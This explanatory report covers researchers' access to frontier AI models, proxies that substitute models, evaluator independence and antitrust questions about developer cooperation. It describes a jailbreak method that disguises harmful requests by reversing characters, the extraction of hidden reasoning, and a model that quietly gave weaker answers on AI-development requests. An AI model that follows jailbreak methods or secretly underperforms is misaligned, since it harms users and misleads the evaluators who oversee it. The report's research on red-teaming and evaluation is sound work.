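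Anthropic requires prior authorisation for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce what its developer has trained it to refuse. Its hacking rules exempt authorised research on the security of computer systems, but its jailbreaking clause has no similar exemption.

OpenAI's October ban on extracting protected reasoning could also prohibit some safety research. In July, independent researchers found that hidden reasoning could leak from three developers' systems, and they had to extract some to prove this. Repeating their test on GPT without permission would probably break the rule now, even if the researchers told OpenAI about the flaw the same day.

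OpenAI's consumer terms prohibit customers from extracting output automatically, which makes it harder for journalists to test the app that the public uses. A reporter who wants to ask ChatGPT 2,000 questions about an election has to type them by hand or use the API, where the answers may differ from what ordinary users see.

Location can prevent researchers from testing models through official accounts. A university in Beijing, for example, can't open one to check how well GPT or Claude handles Chinese medical questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that coauthors in supported countries run the official queries. Sharing only the results probably complies with the rules, but sharing a login doesn't.

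Longpre and colleagues reported that by 2024 companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or explanation. A suspension can stop other projects that depend on the account, even if the researcher later wins an appeal. Longpre and colleagues also described researchers who chose milder tests or told only close contacts what they had found. Those observations came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common such caution is.

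### Which model answered?

An evaluator who wants to compare 30 models needs accounts with many developers, or one account with a router. OpenAI's approval rule therefore affects evaluators who never planned to resell anything. If OpenAI refuses a router, the router's customers can leave GPT out of their comparisons or buy access directly from OpenAI. If they buy it directly, they test GPT through a different route from the other models, which may account for some of the difference in scores.

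Some comparison websites may need OpenAI's approval themselves. If a site lets visitors type a question, read answers from two models and vote for the better one, they write their own prompts and receive GPT's full answers, much as a router's customers do. The site's operator could argue that the comparison is a feature the site adds, which would make it an application. OpenAI's policy is unclear on this.

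Unauthorised proxies create a more serious problem, because they may not supply the model they advertise. Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each of three popular services. The team sent identical questions to the services and the official APIs and averaged the results over three runs.

Some of the differences were large. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent through the official API and about 37 percent through the three services. In a safety test, the team disguised harmful requests by flipping the order of their characters. The official Gemini model's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness, and the services' answers scored about 0.67. A safety researcher who used one of these services would have concluded that Gemini was harder to fool than it was.

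The team checked which models the services were running with a fingerprinting method that asks a model a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed, meaning the answers most resembled those of a model other than the advertised one. Some failures looked like substitutions of a cheaper model. At two services, the answers from "GPT-5" most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But in four of the 11, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same family.

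The team tested the method on six connections of its own, three of which secretly supplied the wrong model. The method gave the right answer 96 percent of the time. The GPT-5 result is still hard to accept at face value, because the supposed GPT-5 at the two services scored only two to eight percentage points below the real one on a mathematics competition. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. The services may have sent only some requests to a cheaper model, or the fingerprint may have been wrong.

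Gemini 2.5 Flash had the correct fingerprint at all three services, even though its accuracy on medical questions collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model but switched off or cut back its reasoning to save money. They found no relationship between a service's price and its loss of accuracy, although 24 combinations are too few to rule one out.

To find these services, Zhang and colleagues looked at papers with public code from two leading 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. They found 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 of which used at least one unauthorised service. Most researchers on the papers that used these services worked in places such as China, where developers restrict official access. If developers close the services, future papers will be more reliable, but many of these researchers will no longer be able to test the models.

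Zhang and colleagues recommend official access wherever possible. Researchers who can't get it should fingerprint the service before and during the study, publish its address and the dates of use, and release the raw answers.

Even an official account doesn't guarantee access to the named model's full capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety. According to Fortune (2026), one paragraph disclosed that Fable would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that it passed some requests to a less capable model.

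An evaluator who measured how well Fable could help with AI research would have published a score that was too low, with no sign that anything was wrong. After a backlash, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed this but wanted the company to drop the restriction entirely. A visible restriction lets an evaluator report which questions the model wouldn't answer properly, but not measure how well it could have answered them.

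### The case for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action if they followed the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets rules for finding and reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the researchers' accounts from suspension.

The idea of protecting good-faith research comes from computer security. Under guidelines the US Department of Justice issued in 2022, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The guidelines protect researchers from prosecution, but they don't stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

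The main objection is that people with bad intentions would claim to be researchers. Someone who asks GPT how to make a nerve agent may type the same words whether she is writing a paper or planning an attack. Likewise, both the July distillers and the researchers who warned developers about the leak had to get models to reveal hidden reasoning. In describing its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI says that it puts safety first where knowledge could help or harm, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards make some beneficial research harder.

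Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers let trusted universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts deserve protection. Alternatively, a developer could keep making these decisions but give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

This is a good reply on legal protection. A promise not to sue people who act in good faith gives a criminal very little, because the developer can still sue anyone who lied about their purpose. Protecting accounts is riskier, since a dangerous answer can do harm before anyone checks who asked. Vetting by universities would reduce that risk but would probably favour people with a university post over freelance journalists and independent researchers.

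### What developers offer instead

OpenAI runs several programmes for outside researchers, with different conditions:

- Its Researcher Access Program subsidises use of the API. OpenAI warns that it replies only to successful applicants.
- Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), safety researchers could apply to test forthcoming models, including o3-mini. They could use the access only for safety research, and OpenAI could review their prompts and the models' answers.
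- Selected life-science institutions can get more detailed answers on sensitive topics if they have a service agreement with OpenAI.
- OpenAI has a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy, which defines good faith in finding and reporting vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *Terms & policies*.

OpenAI also appears to permit some adversarial testing through its bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws. According to an entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, apparently submitted by OpenAI, the programme permits and encourages "responsible red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) by good-faith security researchers. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on unsolicited safety testing, unless OpenAI regards the bounty as an invitation.

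Anthropic offers verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences that give approved users adjusted safeguards. These mainly help people who want to use Claude for security or biology work. Testing whether prompts can bypass Claude's safeguards still requires Anthropic's authorisation.

These programmes give access to people the developer selects, whereas a safe harbour would protect anyone who followed the rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, summarising the 2024 findings, called company practices "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Researchers either waited for programmes that didn't respond or risked losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues described a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programmes.

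OpenAI and Anthropic have since put more effort into embedding a few evaluators than into protecting the many outside researchers. In its September 2026 public letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum asked developers to use embedding to complement broader access for independent researchers, not replace it.

### A leaderboard whose scores become training data

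Suppose a university runs a public leaderboard by putting 1,000 questions to 20 models and asking GPT to score each answer from 1 to 10. It publishes all 20,000 answers with their scores so that others can check the ranking. Six months later, a company unknown to the university downloads the file and trains a rival chatbot to write answers like the ones GPT scored highly.

OpenAI allows benchmarking, so the university broke no rule by running the test. But OpenAI's ban on training substitutes also applies when outputs from an evaluation "are later used or supplied" for that purpose. It isn't clear whose use counts. On a strict reading, the university breaks the rule when the company starts training. On a narrower reading, the university breaks it only by supplying the scores for training, which it never meant to do. The narrower reading makes more sense, since otherwise anyone who published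 GPT's scores would be responsible for what strangers did with them. But the university has no written assurance that OpenAI agrees.

OpenAI may be unable to act against the company. If the company never opened an OpenAI account, it never accepted OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also gives its customers ownership of the models' output, so it would struggle to claim that the company stole its property. That leaves the university as the only party whose access OpenAI can cut off.

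Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI can suspend a customer who violates its policies, but can terminate the contract for a material breach only if the customer fails to fix it within 30 days of written notice. The university could take the file down in that time, but it couldn't recall the copies. The university might also have a defence if it had signed an order form with OpenAI before the October changes, because OpenAI exempts such forms from later policy updates. A researcher who signed up online wouldn't have that protection.

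The university's position would be a little safer if Claude had done the scoring, because Anthropic's usage policy prohibits training on Claude's outputs without authorisation and the university didn't train anything. Anthropic's commercial terms, in a copy kept by ConductAtlas, also prohibit customers from supporting a third party's attempt to train a competing model. Publishing a file for everyone probably doesn't count as support, but reformatting it at the company's request might.

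The university could reduce its risk by publishing only each model's average score. Twenty averages would be almost useless for training, but nobody could check whether GPT had scored the answers fairly, and the university would be ignoring Zhang and colleagues' advice to release raw answers. It could use an openly released model as the judge, though the file would still contain answers written by GPT and Claude. A licence forbidding use for training would show what the university intended, even if the company ignored it. Getting OpenAI's written permission before publishing would be safest, but OpenAI could then delay or prevent the release of a ranking that includes its own models.

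## How independent are the evaluators whom developers admit?

Evaluators under contract see far more than researchers who test models through ordinary accounts, but they usually want the developer to invite them back, while the researchers don't need an invitation for their next project. Critics also say that some evaluators hire people from the companies they examine and rely on donors who have invested in AI.

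Evaluators set out what independence requires in a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025 and again in a public letter in September 2026.

### Five conditions for embedding

The AI Evaluator Forum, which published the letter, is an association of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The letter came out on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, all in a personal capacity. They want every company that builds the most advanced models to embed evaluators on at least these conditions:

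1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and they disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. No leading AI company owns or governs them, has other significant business with them, or makes their payment depend on what they find.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators can explain how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees.
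3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence, along with the terms they work under, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company has a limited time to make redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators, for example by suing them, over reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators can count on keeping their funding even then.
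5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The only exceptions protect sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

The signatories rule out "other" significant business, which still allows a developer to pay its evaluators, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

The limits on redaction also allow more than they appear to. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment. According to METR, Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". Anthropic could defend that as protecting intellectual property, or even public safety. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, that METR had "complete independence to form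 their own conclusions". METR did have that independence, but the signatories also want evaluators to be free to publish the evidence.

Other recent arrangements clearly do not meet the conditions. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, so the reviewers lacked full editorial control. Anthropic has given up that right for METR's embedded team, but it still withholds model architecture from the team, an exception the signatories do not accept.

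OpenAI and Anthropic have each brought in several evaluators, but mostly to examine different questions. This covers more subjects, but readers can compare evaluators' conclusions only when at least two of them examine the same question.

The protection against retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. Balesni, one of the two former OpenAI employees who attribute their dismissal to their contacts with evaluators, wrote that former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties, according to CNBC. OpenAI says it dismissed the two for violating its policies on sensitive information. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator's right to private interviews is much less useful if employees are afraid to speak.

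Most of the conditions restrict developers, and only the one on ownership, business ties and conflicts of interest restricts who can be an evaluator. The signatories included people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who had an interest in asking for more access, though that doesn't make the request wrong.

### How AEF-1 works

The signatories offered AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, as an example of conditions that could become standard. METR staff contributed to it, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described it as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

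AEF-1 consists of conditions that an evaluation should meet and a checklist for recording whether it did. Some conditions set limits, such as Section 2.2: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the company whose model the evaluator tests, so an evaluator that OpenAI controls can't assess OpenAI under the standard, however much it discloses.

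Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The checklist breaks this into questions, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator with a conflict can still do the evaluation, and readers decide how far to trust the result.

METR used the checklist in its *Frontier Risk Report*, and the letter's signatories also listed Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters.

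### Former jobs and future ones

The best-developed criticism of the standard is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026). After he wrote about the Forum's members in November, people involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and he published his objections to it on 3 December. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and has 39 references, nearly all of them specific to AI. Bak-Coleman complained that its drafters had ignored the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

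His simplest objection is that the employment question covers only jobs held during the evaluation. Someone who left OpenAI last month, or who has an offer from Anthropic, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gave three examples:

- One of the evaluators on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
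- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which credits him with work on evaluations and infrastructure in the *Frontier Risk Report*. That report assessed OpenAI, but his recent employment there doesn't appear in its checklist.

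The first example is the most serious because the person had something to gain from Anthropic while assessing it. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's report for it, so METR apparently told readers about the talks even though the checklist didn't specifically ask. This is to METR's credit, but it also supports his objection, since a less careful evaluator could have given the same checklist answer and left the talks out.

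Bak-Coleman claims that no specific question in AEF-1 would catch a job offer. Defenders of AEF-1 could reply that the general duty in Section 2.4 already covers an offer, since it is plainly a "potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation". But people filling in a form usually answer only the questions on it. Adding "in the past 48 months" and a question about job talks would fix most of this problem.

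None of the three examples shows that a conflict of interest changed a finding. In the November assessment, it isn't obvious which finding would have favored Anthropic. Finding a large speed-up in its research might impress investors before a share sale, but it might also alarm regulators.

METR's own conflict-of-interest policy sets a broader test. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes its instruction to write down every potential conflict and how the staff concerned contributed. METR then asks whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test has no time limit and covers friendships as well as jobs. Its weakness is that METR's staff have to predict the outsider's reaction, and they may assume it would be sympathetic.

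Evaluators could avoid the problem by never hiring people from developers, but they would struggle to find staff. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* She told Business Insider that METR had trouble hiring enough researchers even though it had money. Much of the relevant knowledge exists only inside the companies. Keeping former OpenAI employees off assessments of OpenAI would limit hiring less, but those who assessed Anthropic instead would have a financial stake in its failure if they still held OpenAI shares.

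Personal relationships are harder still to write rules about. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, compared METR's staff with accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. He thought METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if its staff had to meet that standard. He was writing in September, before Anthropic announced METR's embedded team, but the terms for that team covered access and publication and wouldn't change staff members' personal relationships.

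### A competitor's stake

AEF-1 bars a company from controlling the evaluator that assesses it, but does not bar the company's rivals from doing so. Bak-Coleman pointed out that OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and Anthropic could control one that assesses OpenAI, without breaking Section 2.2. The evaluator would only have to disclose any shares the competitor held.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in the company's Series A, an early round of fundraising, in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. These facts don't establish whether Anthropic still owns the shares or has any say in how Goodfire is run, as Bak-Coleman acknowledged.

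If Anthropic still has a stake, a damaging report about OpenAI could benefit one of Goodfire's owners, and Goodfire's staff will learn things about OpenAI's training that would be useful to Anthropic. Confidentiality agreements can address the risk of leaks, and Goodfire had announced the investment, so OpenAI could easily have found out about it. Bias also matters less here than it would for Apollo, because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

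The Forum's letter is stricter on this point than its standard, because the signatories don't want any leading AI company to own or govern an embedded evaluator. It's unclear whether they would count a small shareholding as ownership.

One compromise is the rule that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use when they write treatment guidelines. An expert with a tie to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Under a similar rule, Goodfire could report what it found inside OpenAI's models and leave others to judge whether OpenAI's training is safe.

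Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It also says that Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models that compete with Claude. Hugging Face could therefore gain from a critical report on Anthropic without holding equity in it.

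### The next invitation

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' hope of future access. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator assesses his sister's AI company. Their father has invested in the company and funds the evaluator through his charity. During the assessment, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. He worries that he would lose both the job and any future invitations if his report were critical, so he writes a favourable one. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

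Concern about invitations can affect how evaluators write their reports. METR and Redwood acknowledged that the fear of discouraging other developers had affected how they drafted and edited their report on the Hugging Face attack. NPR described evaluators as "navigating a lopsided power dynamic" because they have no uniform rules to rely on.

Disclosing that an evaluator hopes for more access doesn't help readers much. Every evaluator hopes for this, so the statement would appear in every report, and readers couldn't tell which reports that hope had softened. Disclosure helps more when one of an evaluator's staff used to work at OpenAI, because readers can trust that person's judgement a little less.

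A contract can reduce the pressure. If a developer guaranteed an evaluator two years of access and couldn't end the arrangement early, the evaluator could publish a harsh report during most of that time without immediately losing access. The pressure would return as renewal approached. Ruling out renewal would prevent this, but the evaluator would then leave just as it had come to understand the company well.

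Gyges argued that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it whenever it likes. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports leaves this largely unchanged. METR can publish what it learns while it has access, but Anthropic granted that access voluntarily and no regulator requires Anthropic to maintain it.

### Who pays

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the difficulty was, as always, money. He said evaluators need a way to earn a living and that he could not yet see a viable business model.

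METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research* page. The tokens have value, but a developer could do more damage by withdrawing access. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, so it doesn't need developers' fees to pay its staff.

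In his first essay, Bak-Coleman described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move between all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at the grant-making charity Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, which belongs to the Forum. Bak-Coleman also wrote that many of the Forum's members grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has put much of its money into reducing risks from AI.

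He asked readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". He expected the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answered that public trust depends on how the structure looks, whatever the individuals intend.

The oil comparison fits a donor whose fortune depends on a developer's share price. It fits donors who fund evaluators because they fear AI less well, since they might welcome an alarming report more than a reassuring one. Their influence may be clearer in the questions evaluators choose to study. An evaluator funded by people worried about human extinction will probably study whether a model could escape human control before studying whether it gives poor medical advice.

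*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, made a more specific claim, linking METR to Anthropic through the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, which it named as a METR donor. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. The article didn't give the amount donated, so readers can't tell whether METR depends on the money. The connection would count under METR's own test, because it might well lower a reasonable outsider's trust.

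METR has nonetheless published findings that Anthropic didn't want to hear, including that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's warning thresholds. The ties evidently don't prevent criticism, but nobody can tell whether an evaluator without them would have been more critical.

Commercial contractors raise the opposite problem, because the developer pays them directly. The same opinion piece, which argued that Anthropic was building a cartel, put Anthropic's payments to Accenture, Faculty's owner, at $1 billion over five years. That figure needs a better source, such as the contract or a statement by either company.

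If the figure is right, Anthropic would pay Accenture about $200 million a year. That seems like a lot for evaluation alone, and some of it might cover other work. Payments that large would also be hard to reconcile with the letter's rule against other significant business. If Accenture also earned money by installing Claude for its own clients, it would have a second reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic.

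The result is less clear under Anthropic's own test of financial dependence. Accenture is very large and could survive losing Anthropic as a client. Faculty is much smaller, and the people writing the reports might depend heavily on that one contract.

The letter's signatories asked for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but did not specify how it should work. One possibility is a shared fund. Suppose an evaluator spends $12 million a year and three developers pay it $4 million each. A harsh report about one of them could cost it a third of its budget. If the developers instead paid into a fund that guaranteed the evaluator $12 million a year for three years, it would lose no funding over the report until the three years were up. But a fund cannot replace access, which only the developer can provide.

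### Auditors, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Amodei drew a comparison with bank supervisors, but Bak-Coleman thinks the idea comes from nuclear safety, where government inspectors work permanently at power plants. Others look to product safety. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* recommended learning from the TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began by inspecting steam boilers, and setting up trusted assessors before the first disaster.

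Companies pay their own financial auditors, so payment alone doesn't rule out a useful check. The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 showed the danger of a second business relationship, which the letter's signatories want to exclude. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from it. US law has since limited what else auditors can sell to their clients and required an outside board to inspect them. By contrast, AI evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves, and no law requires developers to follow it.

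Nuclear inspectors have a more secure position. They work for the regulator, which can order a reactor to shut down, and the plant can't choose or dismiss them. In the United States, plant owners fund most of the regulator's budget through fees, but they can't reduce those fees to punish an inspector. Like the inspector, an embedded AI evaluator works on site, but it is there at the company's invitation and can't order anyone to stop.

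Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected METR's six researchers to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents, but said he would still rather have the arrangement than not. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called it the best news he had seen all week and hoped that other developers would copy it.

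Evaluators also lack the agreed methods that auditors apply, as Cotra argued. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings in which researchers tested a model. An evaluator with no conflicts of interest would still face that problem and could run a test that misses the danger.

Embedded evaluators tell the public more than bank examiners do. METR publishes its findings about Anthropic, while examiners' reports on American banks are confidential. Examiners can keep their findings private because regulators can force a bank to change. METR can't force Anthropic to change, so its influence comes mostly from what it can publish.

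## Where do rival developers act together openly, and is that lawful?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cooperate openly in two areas. They share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, and their leaders have publicly supported slower development and placing evaluators inside their companies. Competitors can lawfully cooperate on many things, including safety. Whether they break competition law depends on what they agree to do and how it affects customers and rivals.

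### When an agreement breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, applies only if two or more parties agree to restrain trade. A company acting alone can generally choose its customers, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). OpenAI therefore doesn't break section 1 if it decides by itself to refuse a router, but OpenAI and Anthropic may break it if they agree that both will refuse. A company with monopoly power can also break section 2 of the Act on its own, but a court would first need proof of that power.

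An agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and courts can infer a hidden one. OpenAI's contract with an approved router is also an agreement, but courts are usually more lenient about terms between a supplier and its customer than about terms between competitors.

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. Holland & Knight puts price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output in this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

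Safety doesn't easily count as a benefit to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the society was assuming that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers who agreed to train their models more slowly would face the same difficulty, even if their fears were sincere. An agreement to stop fraud would be easier to defend because it would benefit both honest sellers and buyers.

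The European Union's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices" if their object or effect is to restrict competition and they may affect trade between member states. In a concerted practice, companies knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. Because the article covers associations' decisions, a decision by the Frontier Model Forum could fall under it even if the Forum's members signed nothing.

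Article 101 allows an exception if the companies can show that their cooperation improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Developers might find it easier to argue for safety under Article 101 than under the American rule, because they could present safer models as technical progress. They would still have to explain why each company couldn't make its models safer alone.

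### Sharing findings on distillation

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service, and that they wanted to identify and stop those responsible. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. After the July campaign against its models, OpenAI shared its findings with governments and, through the Forum, with other developers.

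The companies haven't published what they exchange. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) listed several things that the think tank CNAS thought they could usefully share, including signs that accounts are connected, where traffic comes from and "hashed prompts". Hashing turns a prompt into a code from which nobody can easily recover the text. If Anthropic and OpenAI both received the same unusual prompt, their codes would match. They would then know that the same people might be targeting both companies, without showing each other what any customer wrote.

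Antitrust concerns have restricted even this work. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to discussing how to identify distillation and hadn't discussed how to counter it. His testimony suggests that when one developer describes an attack, the others decide separately what to do about it. He testified before OpenAI disclosed the July campaign, so members may have gone further since.

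This division is probably the most important antitrust safeguard. In Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, lawyers advised companies to define the purpose of any collaboration narrowly, limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information and keep making their own decisions. They cited a 2014 statement by the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

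By the same logic, OpenAI could probably tell Anthropic that attackers had copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another. Telling Anthropic that a particular router spends $3 million a month on GPT would be much riskier, because Anthropic could use the figure to decide what price to offer. A list of suspicious accounts falls in between, because it helps developers find attackers but may also reveal who their customers are.

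The Forum also has few members, and Just Security noted in August that SpaceXAI and smaller companies weren't among them. If the same distillers attacked a startup, it might therefore not get the warning, and members could gain an unintended advantage over it.

### Would a shared blacklist be a boycott?

No one has reported that the Forum has a common list of banned accounts and resellers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went further and kept one, its legality would depend mostly on what they had agreed to do with the names.

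*Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) gives some support to rivals that only warn one another. Cement makers had exchanged information about contractors who were abusing fixed-price contracts to get more cement than their building jobs required. The Supreme Court allowed the exchange because it helped the sellers avoid fraud and each remained free to decide whom to supply. Developers who warn one another about stolen payment cards or networks of fake accounts could make much the same argument.

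If all three agreed to refuse to serve anyone on the list, that would look more like a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small appliance shop in San Francisco claimed that the department store next door had persuaded manufacturers, including General Electric and RCA, to stop supplying the shop or to charge it more. The defendants replied that customers could buy the same appliances from hundreds of other shops nearby. The Supreme Court held that these alternatives didn't excuse a boycott, even if the victim was too small to matter to the wider economy.

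The Court later narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court held that this wasn't automatically illegal, because a cooperative needs rules to work well. The expelled shop first had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something the shop needed to compete.

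Routers would have a better chance than the stationery shop did of showing that the developers refusing to supply them together control something routers need. A router that lost GPT, Claude and Gemini at once could still sell Chinese and open models, but no other supplier could replace the three it had lost, so a customer who wanted all the leading models through one connection would have to go elsewhere. If a court accepted that argument, a joint refusal could be illegal per se.

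The developers would answer that they were preventing fraud, which makes the market work better. That argument is strong against a proxy that runs 5,000 fake accounts but much weaker against a router whose only fault was that it hadn't completed OpenAI's approval process.

When OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor because a rival had bought the company, Anthropic said it would continue. If the two developers had agreed to refuse each other's banned customers, and OpenAI had banned Cursor, Anthropic would have had to cut it off as well. Cursor's users would have lost Claude because of OpenAI's decision, and Anthropic would have lost the chance to win their business.

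Developers could get most of the benefit of a list with less legal risk by sharing the technical signs of an attack, recording why each account came under suspicion and letting each company investigate for itself. This would be slower than an automatic ban, and some distillers would get through. But it would limit the damage from mistakes, since a router that OpenAI banned in error could keep selling Claude while it appealed.

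### From a public essay to a lawsuit

On 12 September, Amodei called for slower development and proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits. According to Holland & Knight, they might agree that a model able to break into computers at a certain success rate must pass specified safety tests before further development. Amodei also suggested limits on the computing power used in training and on the use of AI to improve AI. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

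Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported the call the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed closer coordination on safety, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. By his account, that work began before Amodei published his essay.

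Three days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies broke section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to. They want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to one of these services since 12 September. They seek triple damages, which the Sherman Act allows, and an order against joint limits on the speed of development, computing power, training or release dates.

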